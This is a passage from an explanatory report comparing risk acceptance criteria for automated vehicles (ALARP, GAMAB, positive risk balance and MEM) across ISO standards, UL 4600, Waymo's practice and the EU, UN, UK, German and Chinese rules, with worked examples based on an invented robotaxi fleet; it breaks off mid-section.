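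The evidence in that case was that Ford could have corrected the design cheaply, and ALARP does not excuse a company for refusing a cheap correction. American courts also often weigh the cost of a safer design against its benefits when they decide whether a product is defective. The difficulty arises when a company rejects a measure that ALARP does not require, such as a sensor that costs £30 million per death averted. A jury that has just met the victim's family may not be persuaded by the calculation, however heavily it favoured safety.

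Passing the test doesn't necessarily settle a civil claim in Britain either. *Reasonably practicable* points out that the general duties in the 1974 act create no rights in civil proceedings. A manufacturer can therefore satisfy the safety regulator and still have to defend its product under other rules. But it would be worse off without any analysis, because it could not show that it had looked for improvements.

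### Little good practice to follow

Most ALARP decisions in Britain involve no calculation. The inspector compares what a company does with recognised good practice, assuming that whoever established the practice has already weighed cost against risk. For example, if good practice requires a guard on a machine, HSE expects the guard to be in place however briefly the machine runs.

Robotaxi developers can follow established good practice for brakes and tyres, but there is little for deciding whether a shape at the kerb is a child. Standards such as UL 4600 are beginning to provide it. For a new technology, HSE tells companies to follow whatever good practice exists, then ask what more they could do and weigh the risk against the sacrifice, so ALARP depends most on calculation in the cases where the figures are least reliable.

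When the potential consequences are serious, HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice than to arguments that a failure is improbable. For a robotaxi, an inspector might insist on a second, independent way of detecting pedestrians even if the developer's simulations suggested that the first would almost never fail. That is sensible, but the inspector would no longer be weighing cost against risk as Asquith described.

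### A standard that moves with the industry

HSE warns that a practice may fail to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable even if every company follows it. If "reasonable" meant whatever other companies do, an industry could keep the standard low by agreeing, even tacitly, not to fit expensive sensors. HSE also says that a high standard does not bind other companies just because a few employers have adopted it, so one ambitious company does not by itself raise costs for everyone. The company that set itself the higher standard may even go back to the accepted one.

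ALARP raises the required safety standard less consistently than GAMAB, under which a safer fleet can become the reference for the next applicant. Under ALARP, the standard rises when a safety measure becomes cheaper or when new evidence shows that a hazard is worse than people thought, but it can fall if the evidence shows that the hazard is smaller.

The age of the equipment matters too. Suppose fitting the better sensor costs £100 a year in a new car but £1,200 a year in an old one, because mechanics have to rebuild the old car's roof and it has only a few years left. The cost per death averted is then £1 million for new cars and £12 million for old ones, almost five times the value of a prevented fatality. For reasons like these, HSE accepts that older plant may remain more dangerous than new plant. A company could therefore comply while running some robotaxis with the sensor and others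 without it in the example city.

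## How ISO standards use the four criteria

Manufacturers mostly rely on ISO standards to argue that an automated vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers vehicles that work as designed and still cause harm, and ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving as a whole. None of them requires a particular value for the acceptable risk.

### ISO 26262 and its integrity levels

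ISO 26262 combines the controllability rating with ratings of how severe the harm could be and how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Together they give an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, which determines the safety measures that engineers must apply. Brake failure in a robotaxi in city traffic gets level D because someone could die, the situation is common, and a passenger in the back can do nothing about it.

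The standard's target for random hardware failures is the closest it comes to an acceptance criterion. At level D, such failures should violate a given safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. For the example fleet, which drives 4 million hours a year, that means fewer than one violation every 25 years. A regulator couldn't convert such targets into a number of deaths, because each covers one safety goal and one kind of cause, and many violations hurt nobody. Engineers may also base the target on field data from similar, well-trusted designs, which is close to the reasoning behind GAMAB.

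Salem and colleagues find a further problem by comparing ISO 26262 with IEC 61508, the general safety standard it is based on. IEC 61508 separates how much a safety function reduces risk from its integrity, the probability that it works as specified. ISO 26262 merges the two. An emergency braking function could work as specified every time, and so have perfect integrity, but still fail to save pedestrians because its specification lets it start half a second too late. Salem and colleagues accept that the merged approach worked for driver assistance, but want engineers to assess the two separately for an ADS.

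### ISO 21448 and the choice of a principle

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm caused by gaps in the specification or by the limits of the technology, even if no part has failed. The late braking function is a problem of this kind. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lorry with sheets of ice on its load. An automated car behind it cannot detect the ice properly, so it keeps its usual distance, and the ice slides off and hits the car.

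Work on the standard began in 2016, and ISO published the full version in June 2022. Compliance is voluntary, but a German regulation accepts it as enough to show that a safety assessment is state of the art.

The manufacturer first lists the dangerous ways the vehicle could behave. It can set a behaviour aside if every resulting hazard is either harmless or generally controllable. For the rest, it must specify an acceptance criterion, then derive validation targets to show that the vehicle meets it. ISO 21448 lists GAMAB, PRB, ALARP and MEM as possible grounds for the criterion, but it does not rank them and it permits others. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) identifies only one other proposal, "effectively no fleet incidents".

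The choice of criterion determines what evidence the manufacturer has to collect. According to Betschinske and colleagues, MEM requires statistics from the country where the vehicle will be sold, PRB requires an analysis of how much risk the system removes, and ALARP requires a study of whether further measures are feasible. For GAMAB, the manufacturer can adopt the acceptance criteria of a comparable established system.

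Putze and colleagues point out that the standard's binding clauses allow qualitative acceptance criteria throughout, although all four of its examples are normally quantitative. They also find that it has few firm requirements compared with ISO 26262 or the aerospace standards. In aviation, for instance, a failure with catastrophic consequences must occur less than once in a billion hours.

ISO 21448 requires a vehicle to meet the acceptance criterion, which limits total risk, and also to have no known scenario that could expose particular road users to unreasonable risk. If a developer knows that its system tends to misclassify Burton's motorway construction workers, for example, a good overall record is not enough. But the requirement protects these workers only if the developer has found the problem and considers the risk unreasonable.

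### From accident data to a test distance

An annex to ISO 21448 shows how to get from accident statistics to a validation target, using automatic emergency braking. The dangerous behaviour is braking for no reason, which can cause the car behind to run into the back. The annex requires that this happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. With invented figures, the calculation goes like this:

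1. Drivers in a country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 6 million kilometres.
2. The manufacturer applies a safety factor of 2. Its acceptance criterion is at most one collision per 12 million kilometres due to unnecessary braking.
3. Another car is close behind in one of every ten cases of unnecessary braking, and its driver fails to stop in time in one of five of those. Only one case in 50 therefore ends in a collision, so the system may brake unnecessarily once per 240,000 kilometres.
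4. The validation target is a test drive of about 720,000 kilometres without any unnecessary braking. The factor of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is low enough.

The third step uses this formula:

R = A / (P₁ × P₂ × P₃)

Here R is the permitted rate of the behaviour and A is the accepted rate of harm. P₁ is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it could cause harm, P₂ the probability that nobody then prevents the harm, and P₃ the probability that the harm is severe enough to count. In the example, every collision counts, so P₃ is 1. Without this step, the test drive would have to cover 36 million kilometres.

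The annex doesn't specify which of the four principles it uses. Betschinske and colleagues suggest PRB, since emergency braking exists to prevent rear-end collisions and should not cause more of them than it could prevent. But they note that the comparison ignores the collisions that emergency braking cannot prevent. Suppose human drivers would have 100 rear-end collisions, and the system prevents 50 of these but causes 80 new ones. With no safety factor, the system passes because 80 is less than 100, even though total collisions rise from 100 to 130. This error does little harm while engineers treat every case of unnecessary braking as a collision, because that assumption is so cautious. The third step removes this caution, so Betschinske and colleagues propose an extra factor to correct the comparison.

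Putze and colleagues also fault the formula for treating one dangerous behaviour at a time, although several can lead to the same harm. If the example fleet's developer tested five behaviours that can kill pedestrians, each against a limit of 0.3 deaths a year, the fleet could pass all five tests and still kill 1.5 pedestrians a year. The French method for automated shuttles avoids this by dividing one total limit among all the dangerous situations.

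The annex also assumes that engineers can take the probabilities from existing field data. Putze and colleagues object that an ADS influences these probabilities through its own decisions. A robotaxi that takes motorways more often than the average driver will also spend more time behind lorries, so data on average drivers would understate its exposure to falling ice.

Targets for individual parts, such as a laser scanner that detects pedestrians, are even less settled. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that ISO 21448 refers to "performance targets" for such parts without defining the term. None of the earlier work it reviews examines whether a part that meets a target under one condition also meets it under another. A scanner that detects enough pedestrians on a clear day might therefore need a separate test in fog.

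### How positive risk balance reached ISO

ISO 21448 could hardly make PRB compulsory, if only because it also applies to driver assistance. PRB is more prominent in a separate set of documents about automated driving.

Eleven companies, including BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, published *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a white paper on safety methods for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. They wanted these methods to produce as much evidence as possible of a positive risk balance compared with average human driving. They offered the paper as a contribution to an industry standard, not as a standard itself.

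The white paper defines acceptable risk as risk that is acceptable to the developer and also meets legal and social criteria. Koopman and Widen object that this seems to give developers an "outsized vote". They also say that the paper defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but appears to aim for a positive risk balance, and they find the link between the two unclear.

The white paper became the basis for ISO/TR 4804, a technical report that ISO published in December 2020. Technical reports provide information and set no requirements. A group at ISO then began to turn the report into a technical specification, which can set requirements. Cieslik and colleagues report that one aim was to base the safety case's structure on the German ethics commission's recommendations.

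The resulting specification, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, appeared in April 2025. It replaced the technical report and added requirements. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, trucks and buses, but exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published. The robotaxis now on the road are therefore largely outside its scope. The specification remains in force, although ISO has listed it for revision since December 2025.

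Clause 6.2 of the specification covers risk acceptance criteria. It separates the requirements and recommendations from five "example solutions", which cover the absence of unreasonable risk, how to select and define a criterion, and what a quantitative criterion looks like. One of them is headed "Quantitative risk balance". Comparing risks is therefore one of several examples in the specification, whereas it was the overall aim for the companies behind the white paper. A manufacturer that preferred ALARP or MEM would presumably need to justify its choice, but not explain why it had departed from a default.

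### A safety case under UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American, non-ISO standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It specifies what a safety case for an autonomous product must address but lets the developer choose the engineering methods. Like the ISO documents, it does not set an acceptable number of deaths.

It sets stricter requirements for the argument, however. Salem and colleagues quote a clause under which a calculated probability of an incident must come with a level of confidence and cover the entire chain of causes. For the example fleet, the developer would have to give not only an estimate of 0.42 deaths a year but also, for instance, 90% confidence that the figure is below 0.8. Since human drivers cause 0.6 deaths, this would show that the comparison is still uncertain. The developer must also keep a log of every hazard it has identified and what it has done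 about each one.

UL 4600 refers to ALARP, according to Cieslik and colleagues, but developers can also use the standard with PRB. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* cites section 16 of UL 4600 on what a credible risk target should take into account beyond a national death rate. If the developer of the example fleet set a target of 0.6 deaths in total without mentioning pedestrians, an assessor could challenge the safety case for not addressing who bears the risk.

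### Waymo's twelve criteria

In public, Waymo mostly compares its cars' crash record with that of human drivers. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company uses together internally before it approves a new version of its driving system.

For the criterion closest to PRB, Waymo compares predicted collision rates, at each level of severity, with a benchmark based on human driving. It also compares the new version of its system with earlier versions, which resembles GAMAB. Another criterion tests how well the system avoids collisions when other road users cause a conflict. The benchmark for this test can be a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger, which answers the objection that average drivers include drunk ones.

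Other criteria cover what a count of total deaths would miss. Waymo examines collisions with pedestrians and cyclists separately, so it would detect the example fleet's 50% increase in pedestrian deaths. It also sets target rates for how often cars stop or get stranded in bad places, and checks compliance with traffic rules. Several criteria concern the company's own work, such as whether engineers have finished the planned safety analyses. When the remaining risk from a problem is above "very low", Waymo tracks the problem to resolution within a set time. This is similar to ALARP's requirement to keep reducing risk, but Favarò and colleagues mention no test of gross disproportion. Nothing in the list corresponds to MEM.

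No criterion is sufficient on its own, and none formally takes priority. Favarò and colleagues say nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources into a single number, so managers combine the results by judgement. They can also attach conditions to an approval, such as excluding dense fog from the ODD, introducing the new version in stages, or capping the distance the fleet drives.

A cap on distance doesn't change a PRB comparison. If the example fleet drove a tenth of its planned distance, it would cause 0.042 deaths a year, still 30% fewer than the 0.06 human drivers would cause over the same distance. But if its true death rate were ten times the estimate, the smaller fleet would cause 0.42 deaths a year and the full fleet 4.2. The cap limits the harm from a wrong estimate, which none of the four criteria does unless the regulator adds a margin for uncertainty.

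At Waymo, the experts responsible for each method propose targets and report the results, a steering committee of senior managers recommends a decision, and a safety board makes it. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, so managers cannot simply set them to fit the results. But the same board approves both the targets and the release. The people who check the safety case are independent of those who carry out the tests, but they also work for Waymo.

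The paper gives no target values, although Waymo has published its methods for some of the benchmarks. An outsider can therefore learn that Waymo checks risks to pedestrians separately, but not how much extra risk to them would stop a release. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a deployment in the past, which suggests that the managers do not approve releases automatically. A regulator still cannot tell from this what would block a future deployment.

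### Who should set the value

Under all these standards, the manufacturer has to justify a criterion, and it also chooses the value.

One reason to leave the value open is that operating domains differ. Based on French accident rates, a worldwide limit of 5 fatal accidents per billion vehicle-kilometres would allow an automated driving system on motorways to be more than twice as deadly as the traffic around it. The same limit would rule out a system on other roads with a rate of 5.5, even though that system would be safer than the human drivers there.

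Societies also differ in how much risk they accept. Nolte and colleagues observe that the public accepts some risks if it sees enough benefit. A town without buses may see more benefit in robotaxis than a city with a good metro. ISO's committees consist largely of engineers, many from the industry, and nobody elected them to decide how many deaths a country should accept. A regulator has a better claim to decide, but Nolte and colleagues warn that regulators first have to build technical expertise, and that rules written without it can accidentally block a technology.

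The main objection is that the company that profits from a launch decides how safe it has to be, and the four principles allow very different limits. In the example city, the old MEM limit would let a company accept almost 17 times as many deaths as human drivers cause, while PRB would require fewer deaths than human drivers cause. ISO 21448 names both principles, so a company could cite either. An assessor might reject the reasoning from MEM, but could not point to a figure in the standard that the company had exceeded.

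Both companies would also call their cars safe. Nolte and colleagues describe "safe" as a word people can agree on while each means something different by it. A resident who hears that a fleet complies with an international safety standard probably won't ask which acceptance criterion the company chose.

Salem and colleagues say that defining valid acceptance criteria involves negotiation across society, which they leave outside the scope of their work. They propose that manufacturers state the risk explicitly so that others can compare it with whatever criteria apply. If the example fleet's operator published its estimate of 0.42 deaths, with the breakdown by type of victim and the uncertainty, a French assessor could compare it with existing services and a British one could ask what a better sensor would cost.

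The arguments for flexibility support different values for different roads and countries, but not letting each company choose its own value for the same streets or keep that value secret. A regulator could set the limit for each type of road and let the manufacturer divide it among hazards, because that division requires detailed knowledge of the system.

Waymo accepts part of this in *safe to deploy* (2025), which says that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready for deployment. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which measures to use. Choosing the measures first makes sense for rare or unfamiliar harms, such as blocked fire engines. It is a weaker reason to delay setting a limit on deaths and serious injuries, which authorities already count and Waymo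 already compares with human driving.

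## The competent and careful driver in UN, EU and UK rules

ISO standards let the manufacturer choose both the acceptance criterion and its value. Vehicle regulators have narrowed that choice by describing a driver that an ADS must match. In UN and UK rules, and to a lesser extent in the EU's, this is the competent and careful driver, someone who has the skill to drive well and uses it.

The competent and careful driver is a standard of conduct that British criminal law has long used to define careless driving. A court can apply it to a single manoeuvre without knowing any accident rate. The average driver, by contrast, is a statistic, calculated by dividing all the deaths on a road network by the total distance people drive on it. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that this average includes people who could drive well but do not always take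 care, as well as people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. To find out whether a fleet kills fewer people than careful drivers would, a regulator needs a death rate for careful drivers, but nobody keeps separate accident statistics for them.

### The target without the bad driving

Suppose the example city's 0.6 deaths a year, over the distance that the robotaxi fleet covers, break down like this (all the shares are assumed):

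| Kind of human driving | Share of distance | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk or exhausted | 2% | 0.21 |
| Speeding or distracted | 18% | 0.15 |
| Careful | 80% | 0.24 |
| Total | 100% | 0.60 |

Careful driving causes 0.24 deaths a year over 80% of the distance. Over the whole distance, it would cause 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.30 deaths a year, or 2.5 per billion kilometres, compared with 5 for the average driver. The example fleet, at 0.42 deaths a year, is therefore 30% safer than the average driver and 40% more dangerous than the careful one. The earlier target of 0.40 excluded only impaired drivers, so the target depends heavily on whether a careful driver may speed.

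The shares of distance are hard to determine because police can test drivers after a fatal crash, but hardly anyone measures how far people drive drunk or too fast without crashing. The careful driver's figure would be 0.27 deaths if the bad driving covered 10% of the distance instead of 20%, and 0.34 if it covered 30%.

The rule for counting crashes can matter as much as the definition of the driver. The table assigns each death to the driver who behaved badly, but some of these deaths happen when a drunk driver hits a careful one, and drunk drivers will hit robotaxis too. Suppose 0.08 of the 0.36 deaths from bad driving occurred in collisions with carefully driven cars. If the fleet's total includes every fatal crash involving a robotaxi, the careful driver's total has to include these deaths too, and it rises to 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.40. The fleet then misses the target by 5% instead of 40%.

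### Human driving in the EU regulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out the EU's rules for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, run between fixed hubs, or park themselves. A national authority must approve each type of vehicle.

Article 2(28) defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations" inside the ODD. The definition does not require the human driver to be careful.

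The careful driver appears only in Annex II. Point 7.1 requires manufacturers to keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, again judged by comparison with similar transport services. When they set their acceptance criteria under point 7.1.1, they must take into account, where available, existing accident data, data on "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", and the state of the art in technology.

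Article 2(28) alone would let the example fleet cause 0.6 deaths a year. Point 7.1.1 would lower the target towards 0.30, but it only requires the manufacturer to take data on careful drivers into account, not to match them, and only if such data exist. A manufacturer could probably defend any target between 0.30 and 0.6.

GAMAB is the closest of the four criteria to the EU rule, which accepts a risk equal to that of a comparable service. But that service has human drivers, so engineers cannot compare its design with the automated system's part by part.

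The definition also combines occupants and other road users in one overall level of risk, so the example fleet's extra pedestrian deaths would not count against the fleet as long as the total fell. Annex II also forbids an ADS to put the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside, but this provision governs what the car does in a critical situation and does not limit how many pedestrians a fleet may kill.

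### A figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

A footnote to point 7.1.1 contains the only number for acceptable deaths in the regulation. Based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU, manufacturers could consider a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation when they bring an ADS to market. For the example fleet, this gives:

10⁻⁷ deaths per hour × 4,000,000 hours = 0.4 deaths per year

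The fleet, with 0.42 deaths, slightly exceeds this limit. The city's human drivers, with 0.6 deaths, have a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The EU limit is therefore lower than the average driver's rate in this city but higher than the careful driver's.

Because the limit is per hour, it allows more deaths per kilometre at lower speeds. At the fleet's average of 30 km/h, it allows 3.3 deaths per billion kilometres. A lorry travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway would be allowed 1, about half the French motorway rate of 1.89 fatal accidents. A shuttle averaging 15 km/h would be allowed 6.7, less than a quarter of the 28.4 for French urban public transport. If the example fleet took back streets and averaged 20 km/h, it would need 6 million hours to cover the same distance, and the limit would rise to 0.6 deaths a year.

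Like MEM, this limit is a fixed number, but it comes from accident statistics instead of background mortality. It is also set per hour of driving instead of per person, so the number of permitted deaths grows with the fleet.

### How much the footnote binds

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) describes the footnote as "merely one example" of how to use accident data. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published this guidance after discussions with an expert working group. It is voluntary and adds no requirements. It confirms that manufacturers may use any metric, such as deaths per kilometre, deaths per trip or a qualitative measure, if they can show that the vehicle is at least as safe as comparable services in the same ODD.

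According to the guidance, the figure is also weak because the accident data behind it do not separate competent and careful drivers from other drivers, or show which accidents modern safety technology would have prevented. Under point 7.1.1, manufacturers are to take both factors into account where data exist. A manufacturer that adopted 10⁻⁷ without further argument might fail to comply with that point, which the footnote explains.

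Ciuffo and colleagues are especially wary of statistics limited to fatal accidents, because the people in such accidents, whether or not they caused them, do not represent competent and careful drivers. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they have dealt with this bias, and one suggested way to compensate for missing data is to set a more ambitious threshold. In the example city, a manufacturer that knew only the average of 0.6 deaths might aim for 0.3, and would then have to justify the factor of two. The French factor of five serves a similar purpose, but the state chose it.

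The manufacturer also chooses the comparable service. In a conceptual table, Ciuffo and colleagues pair robotaxis with taxis, shuttles with buses, hub-to-hub vehicles with lorries, and valet parking with ordinary parking. If no data exist on a truly comparable service, manufacturers may rely on expert judgement instead of using data on a less similar one. This is sensible where the alternative is a misleading number, but it also lets a company with poor data avoid a numerical comparison unless the approval authority objects.

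According to an appendix on safety targets, the acceptance criterion addresses the risk that remains after the other approval requirements are met, mostly from rare situations that no explicit requirement covers. Under those other requirements, the manufacturer must have a suitable safety management system, and the ADS must meet general performance requirements and handle specified scenarios. For instance, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

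According to the appendix, manufacturers combine the residual risks from these situations into a global residual risk and compare it with the threshold. It warns that just adding up the risks can lead to wrong conclusions. Among other methods, it recommends simulating the scenarios and weighting each by how often it occurs in the ODD. Manufacturers may also consider that society tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less than ordinary crashes. The appendix suggests it may be good practice to raise the standard over time, but manufacturers can decline to do so, whereas under GAMAB the standard can rise automatically.

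### The amendment of March 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* did not change Annex II, so point 7.1.1 and its footnote keep their 2022 wording. The amendment deals mainly with automated valet parking. Since 2022, the EU has allowed driverless vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The amendment adds the technical requirements that the Commission considered necessary before lifting this limit for valet parking.

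Robotaxis are still subject to the limit, so a company could register the example fleet's 1,000 cars in one year but would need about 27 years to register 40,000 of the same type. Like the caps Waymo can place on its fleet's distance, the limit restricts the harm if the safety estimate is wrong.

The new requirements for valet parking are stricter than the careful-driver standard. At no more than 30 km/h, the car must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path, including those that cut in or cross. A careful driver might still hit a toddler who ran out from behind a pillar. The EU can demand more because a car crawling through a car park can stop within a metre or two, and stopping there rarely endangers anyone. On a busy road, a car that braked for every possible hazard would cause other crashes.

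### A UN regulation waiting for objections

The UN's main rule is draft Regulation No. 185. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the text at its session of 22–26 June 2026 (UNECE, 2026). *Automated vehicles* quotes the regulation's central sentence, which requires the safety of an ADS to be "at least equivalent" to that of a competent and careful person. The manufacturer must also show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk.

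The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations notified the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the draft will be adopted and take effect on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, about a month after the June vote, but the notification is the authoritative source.

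Alongside Regulation No. 185, the forum adopted a global technical regulation with the same comparator. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, its central principle is that these systems should be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognise one another's approvals, whereas a global technical regulation involves no approvals and each country has to write it into its own rules. The lack of approvals suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In January, the American delegate announced that her country intended to publish the draft for public comment, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

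The phrase "at least equivalent" resembles GAMAB's requirement, but the reference driver is an ideal, so there is no accident record or design to examine. Regulation No. 185 also differs from positive risk balance (PRB), which most people apply using the average driver as the reference. With 0.42 deaths a year, the example fleet would pass PRB but fail against the careful driver's 0.30.

### Reference drivers and lists of behaviours

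UNECE's working party on automated vehicles has been drafting guidance on how to apply the comparator. The guidance builds on a British proposal of May 2026, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), which distinguishes approaches based on a reference driver from those based on behaviour. Under the later draft, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers may use either or both, and neither is presumed better. Manufacturers should explain how they determine the careful driver's level of safety and account for national differences. Data on a population of drivers must be appropriately selected and processed before use.

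Under the reference-driver approach, engineers describe a careful driver in numbers, either from crash data or as a simulated model, and compare outcomes. Suppose the model driver reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s². The stopping distance is:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 50 km/h, the model driver needs about 28 metres to stop, while a robotaxi that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs 18. If a pedestrian steps out 22 metres ahead, the model driver hits them and the robotaxi stops in time, so the robotaxi looks much safer.

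Now suppose the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. A careful driver would have noticed the van and slowed to 30 km/h, and with the same reaction time could stop in about 13 metres. The robotaxi, still doing 50 km/h, hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. The model driver had a realistic reaction time but did not slow down as a precaution, so the comparison tested only competence, not care.

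Under the behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer lists what careful drivers do, such as slowing down where a vehicle blocks the view, and shows that the ADS does the same. Engineers can test this on a track before launch, without waiting for rare accidents. An examiner can explain a failure in terms a judge or a pedestrian would understand.

An ADS could behave well throughout a test and still kill more people than careful drivers do. A driving examiner watches a learner for under an hour and infers how that person will drive for years. This works reasonably well because people who can handle one junction can usually handle similar ones. But software may fail in ways that no human learner does, for example by losing track of a pedestrian it has just struck.

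The approaches complement each other, and an authority would learn most by requiring both, but the draft guidance does not require this. The manufacturer of the robotaxi with fast reactions and no caution would prefer the model driver. That choice could affect other countries, because they would have to recognise the resulting approval.

The guidance is unfinished. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records the working party's decision in September to send a revised text to the world forum. The forum is due to consider it informally in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, so Regulation No. 185 could take effect about two months before the guidance on its main comparator is adopted.

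### Two aims in the British act

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to have an authorisation in addition to type approval. A vehicle is authorised only if it can travel autonomously, "safely" and "legally". Nolte and colleagues explain that "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. The Secretary of State for Transport must publish a statement of safety principles and pay particular regard to it when judging whether a vehicle meets that standard.

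The act says the statement must aim to ensure both that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the use of these vehicles makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

The example fleet would serve the aim of safer roads, because it causes 0.42 deaths a year where average drivers cause 0.6, but it would fall short of the careful driver's 0.30. Suppose an improved fleet meets the careful-driver standard exactly, but 60% of its distance replaces bus and tram journeys with almost no risk. The human driving it replaces would have caused only 0.24 deaths a year, so the fleet's 0.30 deaths make the roads more dangerous. The British act covers that increase, at least in its aim of safer roads, whereas the German ethics commission's rule does not.

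The baseline can also change. In January 2026, the government set a target of reducing deaths and serious injuries on British roads by 65% by 2035. If deaths in the example city fell by the same proportion without robotaxis, human driving would cause 0.21 deaths instead of 0.6. A fleet that caused 0.30 deaths would then no longer improve road safety, even though it was no more dangerous than before.

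The government published its draft statement on 17 June 2026. It could have set a standard above the careful driver, but chose equivalence as the minimum. It argued that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the UN rules could delay vehicles that would save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence considered equivalence unambitious, but the announcement *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) stressed that the standard is above the average driver. Research for the Department for Transport found that members of the public accepted the careful-driver benchmark more readily once they understood this. The consultation ran until 9 September, so the final wording may differ from the draft.

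### The draft safety principles

The draft statement contains ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and driving predictably. The government believes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. It may be right, but a behaviour-based test cannot confirm this.

Other authorities are trying to make the standard more concrete. British driving examiners have helped develop behavioural competencies for automated vehicles, drawing on how they assess human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an unusually high benchmark for lane-keeping systems, under which the careful driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

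Principle 10 comes closer to a reference driver. Where developers compare a vehicle with humans, or use data from human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". In the example city, this excludes both groups of bad drivers and suggests a benchmark of 0.30 deaths a year. Developers also could not rely on American crash rates.

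Principle 6 says that vehicles should improve road safety for all, minimise risk to occupants and other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". *Automated vehicles* explains this more strictly, saying that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The example fleet raises pedestrian deaths by half, which clearly conflicts with the explanation, but whether it breaches the principle depends on what "disproportionate" means. The operator could argue that the increase is proportionate because everyone else's deaths fall by more. If the government means that no group should be worse off, it could delete "disproportionate".

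The draft sets no numerical target because, the government says, trials will be too small for statistically significant results, accident rates vary between types of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and crash figures arrive too late for a decision on authorisation. These are good reasons not to demand a death rate before launch, but they are weaker once vehicles are in service. The Secretary of State has to report every year on whether the fleet is achieving both aims of the act, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge the aim of safer roads without numbers. Publishing the method in advance would at least prevent ministers from choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards.

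The British rules combine a GAMAB-like requirement to be as safe as a careful driver with a broad version of PRB that covers effects on the whole road network. Principle 6 also protects particular groups, which neither criterion does. ALARP is almost absent, although it comes from British law. The instruction to minimise risk resembles it, but no principle requires the developer to consider the cost of a further improvement or specifies when the developer may stop.

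### Germany and China

Germany's implementing ordinance for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 governs permits for German roads, separately from EU type approval. Nolte and colleagues find conflicting criteria in it. For an operating area, the applicant must show that the vehicles do not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic. This resembles GAMAB, with local drivers as the reference. But the testing provisions call for evidence that the vehicles are safer than human drivers, which is PRB.

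Other passages are stricter than any of the four criteria. Authorities must revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. Taken literally, this would bar every vehicle from the road, automated or not. Nolte and colleagues expect that courts may have to decide what such wording means. An authority would presumably apply the more lenient passages, but a manufacturer cannot count on this after a fatal crash.

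China announced a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in August 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and excludes automated parking. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) lists requirements for safety management throughout the product's life, for simulation, track and road tests, and for monitoring whether a Level 3 driver is ready to take over. The article mentions no limit on deaths and no comparison with a human driver. However, China's delegate told UNECE's working party in January that the national rules build on the draft global technical regulation and add more detailed provisions. If the national rules kept that regulation's central principle, China also requires systems to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, which would make its standard closer to GAMAB than to positive risk balance, MEM or ALARP.

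## How much driving it takes to show that a criterion is met

An acceptance criterion is only useful if somebody can check whether a fleet meets it. For deaths, which are rare, checking takes an enormous amount of driving. The example fleet covers 120 million kilometres in 4 million hours a year, and its main limits compare as follows:

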